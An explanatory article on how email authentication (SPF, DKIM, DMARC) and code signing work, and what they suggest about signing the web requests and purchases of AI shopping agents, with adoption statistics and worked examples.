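# What email authentication and code signing teach about authenticating the actions of AI agents

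## What a signature proves, and why AI agents raise the question

Email authentication and code signing check where a message or program came from before a computer acts on it. Mail providers use email authentication to judge whether a message that names a bank as its sender came from systems the bank controls. Operating systems use code signing to identify a program's publisher before running the program. AI agents are programs that can browse websites and place orders on a person's behalf, and companies that run them have recently begun to sign the agents' requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) dates the proposal to sign these requests to May 2025 and credits it to Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic between websites and their visitors.

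All of these checks are forms of authentication, which means establishing who sent or made something. The signer attaches a signature, and the verifier checks it and decides what to do next.

### Keys and signatures

A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a message using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A program generates the two keys, which are numbers, as a pair. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Most schemes first run the message through a hash function, which reduces text of any length to a short number called a digest. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest.

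A small example shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works. Let the public key be the pair n = 33 and e = 3, the private key be d = 7, and the digest of the message be 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier, who doesn't know the private key, raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the digest the verifier has computed from the message, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message in transit so that its digest became 5, the two numbers would have differed and the check would have failed. Anyone could work out the private key in this example from the factors of 33, but real keys commonly use an n of more than six hundred digits, and the scheme's security depends on the difficulty of factoring it.

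A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this data. A receiver usually also wants to know who sent the message, whether anyone altered it, whether the sender had permission for the requested action, and whether the message is honest.

A signature reveals whether content was altered after signing, but only in the parts the signer chose to cover. In the scheme Rijo describes for agents' web requests, the signer must cover the site's domain but may leave out the body of the request, which might contain the details of an order.

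A signature identifies the sender only indirectly, because the arithmetic ties a message to a key, and something else has to tie the key to a name. For software this is often a certificate authority, a company that checks a publisher's identity and certifies its public key. For email and agents, the signer usually publishes the key on an internet domain it controls. If a thief has copied the private key, messages the thief signs will pass the check and be wrongly attributed to the key's owner. A signature also remains valid when a message is copied, so someone other than the signer can deliver it. Resending a signed message to a recipient or for a purpose the signer did not intend is called replay.

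A valid signature does not establish authorization, which is the signer's permission to act. A hotel clerk may know exactly who a guest is and still have no right to give that guest the key to someone else's room. A signature also does not show that a message is true, since the calculation does not depend on its truth. A fraudster can generate a pair of keys in a second, register a domain for a few dollars and correctly sign every message under that name. But the fraudster cannot sign as somebody else without stealing a key or subverting the link between key and name. Signatures therefore protect against spoofing, the use of another party's identity, but not against other kinds of fraud.

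### Why early email and software had no sender check

Jon Postel's 1982 specification of SMTP, the protocol mail servers still use to pass messages to one another, had the sending machine state a return address but gave the receiving machine no way to check it. The network then joined a few hundred computers, mostly at universities, research laboratories and military sites, and an administrator who received something odd could often find the person responsible. Public-key signatures were only a few years old and slow to compute, and there was no general directory for looking up a stranger's key. Software mostly reached people on tapes and disks, from a shop or a colleague, so buyers judged the publisher by the packaging and the seller. When downloads took over, operating systems still ran whatever file the user opened. Engineers had to add checks on senders and publishers later, when millions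 of people were already using these systems.

### Agents and the parties to a purchase

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and works out and carries out the steps itself. On the web, it moves between pages, fills in forms and completes transactions. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) uses these actions to distinguish agents from crawlers that only collect text. In an agent-initiated transaction, the agent submits the order. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, counts an order only if the agent fills the cart, enters the delivery and payment details and checks out. It excludes purchases by shoppers who ask a chatbot for advice and then click through to buy.

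Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a coffee grinder that costs less than $150 and will arrive by Friday. The agent searches several shops, chooses a grinder for $129, puts it in the cart, enters the address, pays with the user's stored card, and reports back. The user may never see the shop's website.

Four parties have a stake in that order. The user wants the right grinder at the right price. The agent operator is the company or person that runs the agent and holds its signing key, as Meta does for its Muse agent or OpenAI for ChatGPT. The merchant, whose website receives the order, wants to know whose agent is calling and whether the payment could later be reversed. The payment firm needs to know that the cardholder agreed to this purchase. A signature from the operator would help the merchant identify whose agent is calling, but it would do little for the payment firm because it carries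 no evidence that the user allowed anyone to spend $129. Several companies are developing mandates, which are signed records of what a user has permitted, to provide that evidence. Who pays when an order goes wrong is also unsettled. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, that agents cannot take full part in the online economy until somebody solves payments and liability.

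Without signatures, a merchant has only weak evidence of who is visiting. A visiting program normally gives its name in a line of text called the user-agent string, which, as Rijo points out, any program can copy. The return address in early email had a similar weakness, and people exploit the user-agent string in the same way. HUMAN Security compared the names that AI crawlers gave with the networks they came from, and found that a significant portion of the requests claiming to be from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else. Behavior is not conclusive evidence either. An agent that moves quickly through product pages to the checkout might be a shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and the company acknowledges that the two can behave identically. HUMAN Security sells bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, but this admission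 does little to promote its product.

### How much of the web's traffic is automated

Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, reported that automated requests overtook human ones in early June 2026, by 57.5% to 42.5% on Cloudflare's count. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to the company's own review of the year, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Many headlines applied the figures to the whole internet, a claim they do not support.

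Cloudflare was counting requests for HTML content, which in practice means web pages, according to its description of the chart, quoted by the marketing publication Affiverse. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that the count leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email. People still account for most web requests of all kinds. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same Cloudflare service, puts the automated share of all requests at 35.49% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. Part of the gap between the two counts probably arises because a person's browser also requests a page's images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler often requests only the page.

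Both percentages are also estimates. Cloudflare scores each request and, as defined in its *Bot classes*, treats scores from 1 to 29 as automated and scores of 30 or more as human. A change in the scoring can therefore look like a change in traffic. On September 24, 2026, the automated share of all requests rose by about two percentage points in a single day, with simultaneous jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies requests.

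Very little of this traffic is agents buying things. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, says in IBM's *The web's top user?* that much of what Cloudflare captures is scraping and indexing, which went on long before agents. By TechnologyChecker's figures, AI-related bots of all kinds made up about a third of bot traffic in June 2026. Within AI crawling, collecting training data accounted for 47.62% of requests in the third quarter, and mixed-purpose crawlers for 38.86%. Another 3.66% were "user action" requests, which fetch pages because a person asked for something, and most of those need not involve a purchase. Request counts can also overstate how many tasks agents are doing because, as Whitnah's colleague Sandi Besen observes, one question to a research agent may set off twenty searches.

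HUMAN Security's data on its own customers come closer to measuring purchases. Agents and agent-driven browsers produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, and 2.3% of agents' activity over that year was on checkout pages. Multiplying the two suggests that agents on checkout pages made roughly four of every ten thousand AI-driven requests.

That estimate predates a steep rise in agent orders, which started from a tiny base. Forter recorded 197 times as many over the sales period of late November 2026 as in the previous year's peak season, helped by Muse, which Meta had launched in September. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled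 over the same days of 2025. Shoppers' caution may be part of the reason agents' orders were so few. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

All of these counts may be too low, because agents that operate an ordinary browser can pass for people. Osmonbekov notes that they routinely evade detection systems.

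### Default distrust

For most of their history, mail servers accepted messages and computers ran programs unless there was a particular reason to refuse. Under default distrust, the receiver instead refuses or restricts anything unsigned or unauthenticated unless there is a reason to accept it. A signature gives the verifier a name to which it can attach a record of past conduct, but it does not guarantee acceptance, because the verifier may reject the sender based on that record.

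Whether a shop should refuse all unsigned orders depends on who signs. Suppose it receives 900 legitimate orders and 100 fraudulent ones from agents. If a tenth of the legitimate orders and none of the fraudulent ones are signed, the rule stops all 100 frauds but also refuses 810 legitimate orders. If 99% of the legitimate orders are signed, it refuses only nine of them. If half the fraudsters start signing too, under their own domains, the rule stops only 50 frauds, and the shop has to catch the rest by other means. In general, if a share a of L legitimate orders and a share b of F fraudulent orders are signed, the rule refuses L(1 − a) legitimate orders and F(1 − b) fraudulent ones.

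The shop controls neither share directly. Refusing unsigned orders gives honest operators and fraudsters the same reason to sign. A shop that refuses them while few operators sign loses too much business, but operators have little to gain by signing until shops start refusing. Someone large enough to absorb the early losses, or to impose them on others, usually has to move first.

Muse, Grok and ChatGPT placed 90% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November 2026, so the three companies behind them could get most of that traffic signed. But human shoppers do not sign their requests, and 80% of agent orders that week went through the same store pages that people use. A shop that wants to refuse unsigned agents without refusing its human customers must first tell them apart, and detection can also mistake customers for agents. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg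 study in which detection systems misfired on 7% to 15% of real traffic. Forter, which sells merchants an alternative, warns that blanket challenges to automated browsers turn paying customers away.

Websites are nonetheless becoming less open to automation. According to a review by Weiss and colleagues, Cloudflare began in 2025 to block AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its service. TechnologyChecker found that 37.26% of crawler requests received a 4xx error code in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14.39% a year earlier. These codes cover missing pages as well as refusals, but missing pages alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise. Much of this blocking relies on names, network addresses and guesses about behavior. It is still an open question whether websites and payment firms could instead normally require a valid signature for an agent's actions, and how many legitimate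 users and operators that would shut out. Email and software distribution have each faced a version of this question.

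## How SPF, DKIM and DMARC check a message

Email authentication combines three checks that engineers first developed separately. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) tests whether the sending server is on a list that its domain published. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) tests a digital signature. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) compares the domains that passed those tests with the sender address the reader sees. All three take their data from DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. Normally, only someone who controls a domain can add records to its part of the directory, so receivers treat a record there as coming from the domain's owner.

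An email carries two sender addresses. The sending server gives the first, called MAIL FROM, before it transmits the message, and other servers send failure notices to that address. Readers seldom see it. Mail programs display the second address, which appears in the From line at the top of the message. SMTP does not require the two to match, and there is often a good reason for them to differ. For example, a company that sends newsletters for its clients may put its own address in MAIL FROM to learn which deliveries failed.

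### SPF: which servers may send

Suppose a shop called Fern & Pine owns the domain fernandpine.example. It sends some mail from its own server and the rest through an office email provider. Its SPF record is one line of text in DNS:

```
fernandpine.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.25 include:officemail.example -all"
```

*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how a receiver uses the record. The receiver notes the connecting server's IP address and takes the domain from MAIL FROM. It then looks up the domain's text records and keeps the one that begins with "v=spf1". If there is no such record, the result is "none", and if there is more than one, the result is a permanent error. The receiver reads the record's entries from left to right and stops at the first that matches the server. If that entry has no sign in front of it, the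 result is a pass. A minus sign gives a fail, a tilde gives a "softfail", and a question mark gives "neutral".

The ip4 entry in the shop's record matches a single server. The include entry makes the receiver run the whole check again, with the same server address, against officemail.example's record. If that check passes, the entry matches and the shop's mail passes. If it fails, the receiver moves on to the next entry in the shop's record. Kitterman concedes that "include" was a poor name and suggests that "if-match" would have been better. The receiver uses only the result of checking the other record and does not copy its contents.

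The last entry, "all", matches every server, so its sign sets the result for servers the record has not listed. With -all, the domain owner states that those servers have no permission to use the domain. With ~all, the owner states only that they probably have none, and a receiver should not reject a message on that basis alone but may examine it more closely. Even after an outright fail, the standard lets the receiver decide what to do with the message.

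When checking SPF, a receiver may process at most ten entries that require further DNS lookups. Include entries and entries that refer to a server by name count toward the limit, but ip4 entries do not. Entries inside included records count too. If a firm includes four services and each service's record includes two more, a full check needs 4 + 8 = 12 lookups and ends in a permanent error. Because the receiver stops at the first match, servers listed near the start of the record still pass, so the fault may affect only some of the firm's mail. Without a limit, an attacker could publish a record full of references to a victim's domain and send mail to thousands of receivers, whose queries would flood the victim's DNS servers.

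SPF uses no digital signature and does not check the From line, which shows the reader who sent the message. A fraudster can therefore register a domain, list a server in its SPF record, and pass the check with a bank's address in the From line. SPF also checks only the last server to handle the message, so a genuine message often fails when one mail system forwards it to another.

### DKIM: a signature on the message itself

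A DKIM signer adds a header field to the message, which mail programs normally hide. One from the shop might look like this, with the long values cut short:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
  d=fernandpine.example; s=inv26; h=from:to:subject:date;
  bh=9kQz3vT...; b=Hx70pLm...
```

The d= tag names the domain that takes responsibility for the message, and the s= tag gives the "selector", a label for one of that domain's keys. Together they give the DNS name where the public key is stored, here inv26._domainkey.fernandpine.example. The h= tag lists the header fields the signature covers.

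Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe the signing procedure, which uses two hashes:

1. The signer hashes the body of the message, including any attachments, and writes the digest into the bh= tag.
2. The signer hashes the header fields listed in h=, in that order, followed by the DKIM-Signature field itself with the b= tag left empty.
3. The signer applies its private key to the second digest and writes the result into b=.

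The second hash covers the chosen headers and the bh= tag, so the signature also covers the body. A receiver fetches the public key, computes both hashes, compares the first with bh= and uses the key to check the second against the signature in b=. The first comparison fails if someone has changed the body, and the signature check fails if someone has changed a listed header. An optional l= tag lets the signer cover only the first part of the body, but anyone can then add text after that point without breaking the signature.

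Mail servers sometimes rewrap lines or alter spacing in transit, so the signer and verifier first convert the text to a standard form, which the c= tag specifies. The "relaxed" form ignores most differences in spacing and the "simple" form allows almost no change, but adding words breaks the signature under either form.

Selectors let a domain use several keys at once. To replace a key, the domain's owner publishes a new one under a new selector, starts signing with it, and removes the old key once the last messages signed with the old key have arrived. The owner can also give an outside company its own key and later revoke it by publishing an empty value in its place, without affecting the other keys.

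DKIM needs no certificate authority. Crocker and colleagues wanted to keep letting strangers email each other without an introduction. DKIM instead depends on the security of DNS, since an attacker who can forge DNS answers can supply a false key.

The domain in d= does not have to match the From line, so a newsletter company, a forwarding service or a fraudster can add a valid signature under their own domain. The receiver does not have to reject a message if its signature fails.

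### DMARC: matching the visible sender

DMARC connects both checks to the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, explain that its designers chose this line because readers use it to identify the sender, and because it is the only sender field that every message must contain. Let F be the domain in the From line, M the domain in MAIL FROM, and D the domain in the d= tag. Then

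```
DMARC passes  =  (SPF passes AND M aligns with F)
                 OR (DKIM passes AND D aligns with F)
```

If a message carries several DKIM signatures, one that is valid and aligned is enough.

Alignment has two modes. In strict mode, the two domains must be identical. In relaxed mode, the default that nearly all owners use, they need only belong to the same organizational domain, usually the name the owner registered. For example, foo.example.com aligns with news.example.com in relaxed mode because both belong to example.com, but foo.example.net does not. Relaxed mode suits firms that send from many subdomains, but anyone who gains control of one subdomain's records can send mail that passes the check for the whole organization.

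A domain owner turns DMARC on by publishing a record at a name that begins with "_dmarc". The p= tag in that record states a policy for mail that fails:

- p=none, the monitoring policy, expresses no preference.
- p=quarantine marks failing mail as suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder.
- p=reject declares that any failing message is an invalid use of the domain.

Quarantine and reject are DMARC's enforcement policies. Every DMARC policy is only advice to the receiver, which may deliver mail that fails under p=reject or discard mail that passes.

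All three standards avoid penalizing domain owners who are still testing. Receivers must treat a neutral SPF result as if the domain had no record, because harsher treatment would discourage owners from trying SPF. A DKIM signer can mark a key as a test, and verifiers must then treat messages signed with it no worse than unsigned mail. Under DMARC, receivers must not change how they handle a message because of a p=none policy. These rules made it safe for owners to start using the standards, but also meant that starting brought no immediate protection.

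An owner who publishes p=none can still receive reports about mail sent under the domain. The record's rua= tag gives an address for aggregate reports, which participating receivers should send at least once a day. Each report lists the IP addresses that sent mail under the domain, with the number of messages from each and their SPF, DKIM and DMARC results. The reports are in a format for software to read, and many owners pay a company to process them. An owner may learn from them that a forgotten server or an outside contractor is sending genuine mail that fails DMARC. Herr and Levine require owners to fix such mail before moving to an enforcement policy, and warn that finding all of it can take many months. Receivers do not have to send reports, and some decline because of the cost or their users' privacy. Most also refuse to send the more detailed reports on individual failures, which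 can contain text from the messages.

### A genuine invoice

Fern & Pine hires a mailing service, Sendwell, to send its invoices. Sendwell generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and gives the public key to the shop to publish. These are the relevant records, with the public key cut short:

```
bounce.sendwell.example.               TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/24 -all"
inv26._domainkey.fernandpine.example.  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBg..."
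_dmarc.fernandpine.example.            TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject;

rua=mailto:reports@fernandpine.example"
```

An invoice leaves Sendwell's server at 198.51.100.17. Its MAIL FROM address is inv-4471@bounce.sendwell.example, its From line shows billing@fernandpine.example, and it carries the DKIM signature shown earlier.

The receiver checks SPF first. It looks up the SPF record for bounce.sendwell.example, which allows every address from 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255. SPF passes, but for Sendwell's domain, which does not align with fernandpine.example. The receiver then fetches the key at inv26._domainkey.fernandpine.example, recomputes the two hashes and finds the signature valid. The d= tag contains fernandpine.example, which is identical to the domain in the From line. DKIM therefore passes and aligns, so the message passes DMARC.

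Adding Sendwell to the shop's own SPF record, as administrators often do in such cases, would not help here, because the receiver looks up the domain in MAIL FROM and never consults the shop's record. To align SPF as well, the shop would have to give Sendwell a return address under its own domain, such as bounce.fernandpine.example, and publish an SPF record there. If the shop did neither this nor the DKIM setup, and Sendwell signed only as d=sendwell.example, the genuine invoice would pass SPF and DKIM but fail DMARC.

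The arrangement also lets Sendwell sign any message as Fern & Pine, because Sendwell holds a private key for the shop's domain. A receiver therefore can't tell whether the shop approved a particular invoice.

### A forged copy

A fraudster obtains the invoice, replaces the bank account number and sends the altered invoice to another customer from a server at 203.0.113.66. The From line still shows billing@fernandpine.example.

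If the fraudster also uses the shop's domain in MAIL FROM, the receiver checks the shop's SPF record. The sending server is neither 192.0.2.25 nor one of the office provider's, so the receiver reaches -all and SPF fails. The copied DKIM signature also fails, because the new account number changes the body's digest so it no longer matches bh=. The fraudster could write the new digest into bh=, but that would change the second hash, and only someone with the private key could compute a matching b= value. Because both checks fail, the message fails DMARC.

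The fraudster might instead use their own domain, freshpost.example, for MAIL FROM and for a new DKIM signature. SPF and DKIM would then both pass, but freshpost.example doesn't align with fernandpine.example, so the message would again fail DMARC. The shop's policy is p=reject, so the receiver has good reason to refuse it. If the receiver sends reports, the shop will soon see that someone has been sending mail in its name from 203.0.113.66.

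If the fraudster had changed nothing, the message would pass DKIM wherever it was sent, because DKIM covers neither MAIL FROM nor the address to which a server actually delivers the message. Spammers have exploited this weakness, known as the replay problem.

### The 2026 revision

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the original DMARC specification in 2015 as an informational document. RFC 9989, called DMARCbis during drafting, replaced it in May 2026. The new specification is a Proposed Standard, a step below DKIM's status of Internet Standard, and two companion documents cover the reports. The formula for passing has not changed, and according to EmailKarma's *preparing your dmarc records for dmarcbis*, most existing records will continue to work as they are.

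Receivers used to find the organizational domain by consulting a list of suffixes, such as .com and .co.uk, under which separate owners register names. But the old specification did not define which list to use or how often to update it, so two receivers could reach different answers. Receivers now search DNS in a procedure called a tree walk. For a.mail.example.com, a receiver looks for DMARC records at that name, then at mail.example.com, example.com and com. The organizational domain is normally the shortest of these names that has a record, although owners can mark the boundary explicitly with a new psd= tag. The search stops after eight queries so that an attacker cannot overload a receiver with very long names.

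The revision also drops the pct= tag, which owners could use to introduce enforcement gradually by asking receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Herr and Levine report that receivers usually applied the tag inaccurately unless its value was 0 or 100. With a new tag, t=y, owners can mark a policy as a test and ask receivers to apply the next weaker one, so that reject becomes quarantine and quarantine becomes none.

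The most consequential change may be to the meaning of p=reject. Receivers must not refuse a message solely because it fails under that policy, since forwarding and mailing lists can make genuine mail fail. If they know nothing else about the message, they must treat it as if the policy were quarantine. Domains that publish p=reject must sign with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone, and domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish it. Herr and Levine doubt that any of this advice will change what receivers do. The text is also slightly inconsistent, because one passage uses "should not" for rejecting on this basis, which in IETF standards is weaker than the "must not" used elsewhere.

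The working group also debated removing SPF from DMARC, because outsiders can pass as a domain whose list of approved servers is too broad. The group could not agree, so it kept SPF.

### What the checks leave out

DMARC protects the exact domain in the From address, but many mail programs show a display name more prominently. A fraudster can send from x91@freshpost.example with the display name "Fern & Pine Billing", and the message can pass every check because it did come from freshpost.example. Mail from a similar-looking domain that the fraudster has registered, such as fern-and-pine.example, can also pass. Herr and Levine place both tricks outside DMARC's scope.

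The checks also do not identify the individual author. They validate the domain fernandpine.example but not the "billing" in front of it. Whether one employee can send mail as another depends on the shop's own mail system. An intruder who logs in to an employee's account can send mail that passes, because it leaves through the usual server with the usual signature.

A receiver also cannot tell the sender's intentions from a pass, so Herr and Levine encourage receivers to keep their other defenses against abuse. A receiver can judge an authenticated domain by its past mail, but a newly registered domain has no past mail.

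DMARC applies only to domains whose owners have chosen to use it. If a receiver finds no DMARC record for the domain in the From line, the result is "none", not "fail", even if the message has no valid signature and comes from an unlisted server. The standard does not tell receivers what to do with such mail, so they would have to decide for themselves to distrust it by default, for example by refusing mail from any domain without a record.

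## Email authentication from voluntary record to mailbox-provider requirement

For most of the two decades after SPF appeared in 2003, domain owners could choose whether to authenticate their mail, and receivers usually delivered it either way. Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of delivery for large senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Many popular domains now have DMARC records, but more than half of their owners still do not ask receivers to act against all mail that fails the check.

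### Slow growth without compulsion

SPF spread gradually. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) compares its own scan, in which about 3% of SPF records were faulty, with surveys going back to 2014. DMARC came later and was rare at first. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) reports that in January 2017, 47.7% of the million most popular domains had an SPF record and only 3.1% had a DMARC record. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) counts 458,467 domains with DMARC in a similar list in July 2026.

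| Date | Top million domains with SPF | With DMARC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 37% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2015 | 42.3% | 1.1% | Czybik and colleagues (SPF), Hu and Wang (DMARC) |
| January 2017 | 47.7% | 3.1% | Hu and Wang |
| October 2017 | 49.3% | 4.6% | Hu and Wang |
| 2023 | 60.2% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| July 2026 | about 62% | about 46% | Berezin |

The researchers used different rankings of popular sites, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. But DMARC's share grew tenfold after October 2017, while SPF's has hardly changed since 2023.

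Counts of domains understate how much mail was already authenticated, because a few large senders account for much of the mail. The news site Firstpost reported early figures from Google showing that 89.1% of the messages reaching Gmail came from servers that passed SPF and 76.9% carried DKIM signatures, when only about 80,000 domains had DMARC policies. A receiver of Google's size could therefore have required some authentication without refusing most of its users' mail, long before most domains had records.

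### Why administrators held back

Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains why adoption was so slow. Nine took part, seven in writing and two in interviews. One explained that an email provider has little reason to publish an SPF record itself, but wants everyone who writes to its customers to have one. A record mainly protects other companies' users, because it helps those companies' servers recognize forgeries. The domain owner does the work and gets a better reputation in return, which the researchers considered a rather vague benefit. Banks and social networks had more to gain because forged mail could damage their reputations.

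The administrators' own systems fit this account. Of the eight services the researchers had data on, out of nine, seven checked incoming mail against all three standards, but only three published both an SPF and a DMARC record. Two administrators also pointed out that domain owners faced no penalty for having no records, since receivers usually delivered their mail unless something else about it looked malicious.

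Hu and colleagues explain the slow start with a model that Ozment and Schechter had developed for internet security protocols in general. Suppose n domains have adopted the standards. The benefit to each adopter, B(n), rises with n because it can authenticate more of its incoming mail. The cost, C(n), has a fixed part for setting up the records and a variable part for dealing with domains that have no records or faulty ones. The variable part shrinks as n grows. Adoption pays only if

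```
B(n) > C(n)
```

and the smallest n for which this holds is the critical mass. Below that number, each owner does better by waiting, even if all of them would gain by adopting together.

The model may overestimate further adoption once many domains have published records. A receiver can check other domains' mail without publishing a record of its own, so owners who don't publish still get much of the same benefit. Other domains' records therefore give an owner little extra reason to publish, unless receivers start treating mail without records worse.

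The administrators also described practical obstacles. Some did not control their domain's DNS records. At large universities, departments hired mailing services without telling the central IT office, so nobody had a complete list of legitimate senders. Overlooking one could cause receivers to reject genuine mail, which gave domain owners a reason to choose a weak policy. Receivers also had a reason to be lenient, since retrieving a message from the spam folder was sometimes easier than persuading its sender to fix a record.

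The researchers acknowledge that nine volunteers are too few to show how common each of these reasons was. They concluded that adoption would be hard to start without outside pressure or incentives, and suggested that governments or major email providers might require records from sensitive domains, such as those of banks and public agencies.

### The US directive of 2017

On October 16, 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave federal civilian agencies one year to adopt p=reject.

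DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells DMARC monitoring, found DMARC records on 76.4% of 3,746 .gov domains, compared with 30.4% of all the domains it scanned. About 33% of the .gov domains published p=reject, compared with 6.0% overall. DMARCguard credits the directive for the high adoption.

A comparison with universities suggests that the directive did more to get domains to enforce DMARC than to get them to publish records. It did not apply to .edu domains, yet 84.0% of those had DMARC records. Only about 18% of them published p=reject, roughly half the .gov share. The .gov figures may understate the directive's effect, because state and local governments, which it does not bind, also use .gov domains. DMARCguard ran its scan more than seven years after the deadline, so the results do not show how many agencies met it.

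### The bulk-sender rules

In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023), who manages Gmail's security products, wrote that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, which Yahoo publicly supported.

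Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to set up SPF or DKIM. According to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must set up both, align the From line with at least one of them, and publish a DMARC record. These bulk senders must also let people leave marketing lists with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

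Google counts all the mail from one registered domain toward the threshold. A shop that sends 2,500 messages a day from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain for promotions is therefore a bulk sender. A sender that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Yahoo did not set a number. Marcel Becker, a product director at Yahoo, said in comments published by the email delivery company Mailgun that a sender of 4,999 messages still has to follow the rules.

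Google gave senders time to find their mistakes. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported that Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of noncompliant messages and planned to start gradually rejecting such mail in April 2024. Microsoft began enforcing similar rules for its consumer addresses at outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com on May 5, 2025, according to the security company Proofpoint. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement with temporary and permanent rejections.

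A temporary rejection carries an error code beginning with 4, and the sending server normally tries again later. A code beginning with 5 means the receiver has permanently refused the message. If a bulk message fails SPF, for example, Gmail may return 4.7.27 and slow the sender down, or return 5.7.27 and block the message. Google is more lenient about a missing DMARC record. It lists a temporary error code for that fault but no permanent one, and the only penalty it lists in its table is that the sender loses access to help with delivery problems.

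### Why large senders complied

*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users by the end of 2024, and few companies that email the public could do without access to them. Suppose a retailer has 400,000 subscribers who use Gmail and 500 who use a local internet provider. Each subscriber brings in a dollar of profit a year, and setting up authentication costs $20,000. If only the local provider refuses unauthenticated mail, the retailer loses $500 a year by ignoring the rule, and the provider has to deal with customers whose newsletters have stopped arriving. If Gmail refuses it, the retailer stands to lose $400,000 a year and will pay for the work. It can then meet Yahoo's and Microsoft's rules at little extra cost, because the three companies have nearly the same requirements.

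Email hosting for organizations has become concentrated too. By Berezin's count, Google receives mail for 21.8% of popular domains that accept email and Microsoft for 16.8%, or 38.6% between them. The next named provider, Proofpoint, has 1.9%. In data from November 2019, Google and Microsoft together had about 24%, even though that count included domains that used either company only as a backup. The share of domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026.

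The 38.6% mostly represents organizations that use Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 for mail at their own domains. All of Gmail's personal accounts add only a domain or two to the count, so the figure does not measure the share of mailboxes that the new rules protect. Google applies its sender rules to personal accounts but not to Workspace accounts, so the two companies' leverage over bulk senders came mainly from consumer mailboxes. Their position in business email would allow them to extend the rules to many more recipients, but a mistaken filtering decision at either company could also disrupt mail to many organizations at once.

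### The fall in unauthenticated mail

Kumaran gave the results of the 2024 rules to Davey Winder, who reported them in *Forbes* that October. Unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, 265 billion fewer had been sent in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following good security practices. If the first two figures cover the same period, Gmail users were still sent about 143 billion unauthenticated messages, instead of about 408 billion (265 billion ÷ 0.65).

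Many senders did change their settings. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Valimail sells DMARC services, but one would expect a rush just before Google's deadline. Google's figures do not show how much of the fall came from legitimate senders who began to authenticate their mail and how much from senders who gave up.

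They also don't show how much fraud the rules prevented, because the number of unauthenticated messages also falls when fraudsters start signing mail under their own domains. Wen reports that Gmail users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google had also introduced new AI filters, one of which blocked 20% more spam, so the sender rules can't explain the whole drop.

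### Publishing without enforcing

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept p=none from bulk senders. Of the 458,467 domains with DMARC in Berezin's data, only 46.9% had an enforcement policy that covered all their mail:

```
458,467 × 0.469 ≈ 215,000 domains enforcing
458,467 − 215,000 ≈ 243,000 domains not fully enforcing
```

About 21.5% of the top million domains enforce DMARC, meaning their owners ask receivers to act on all failing mail. The rest have no DMARC record or have one with a weaker policy.

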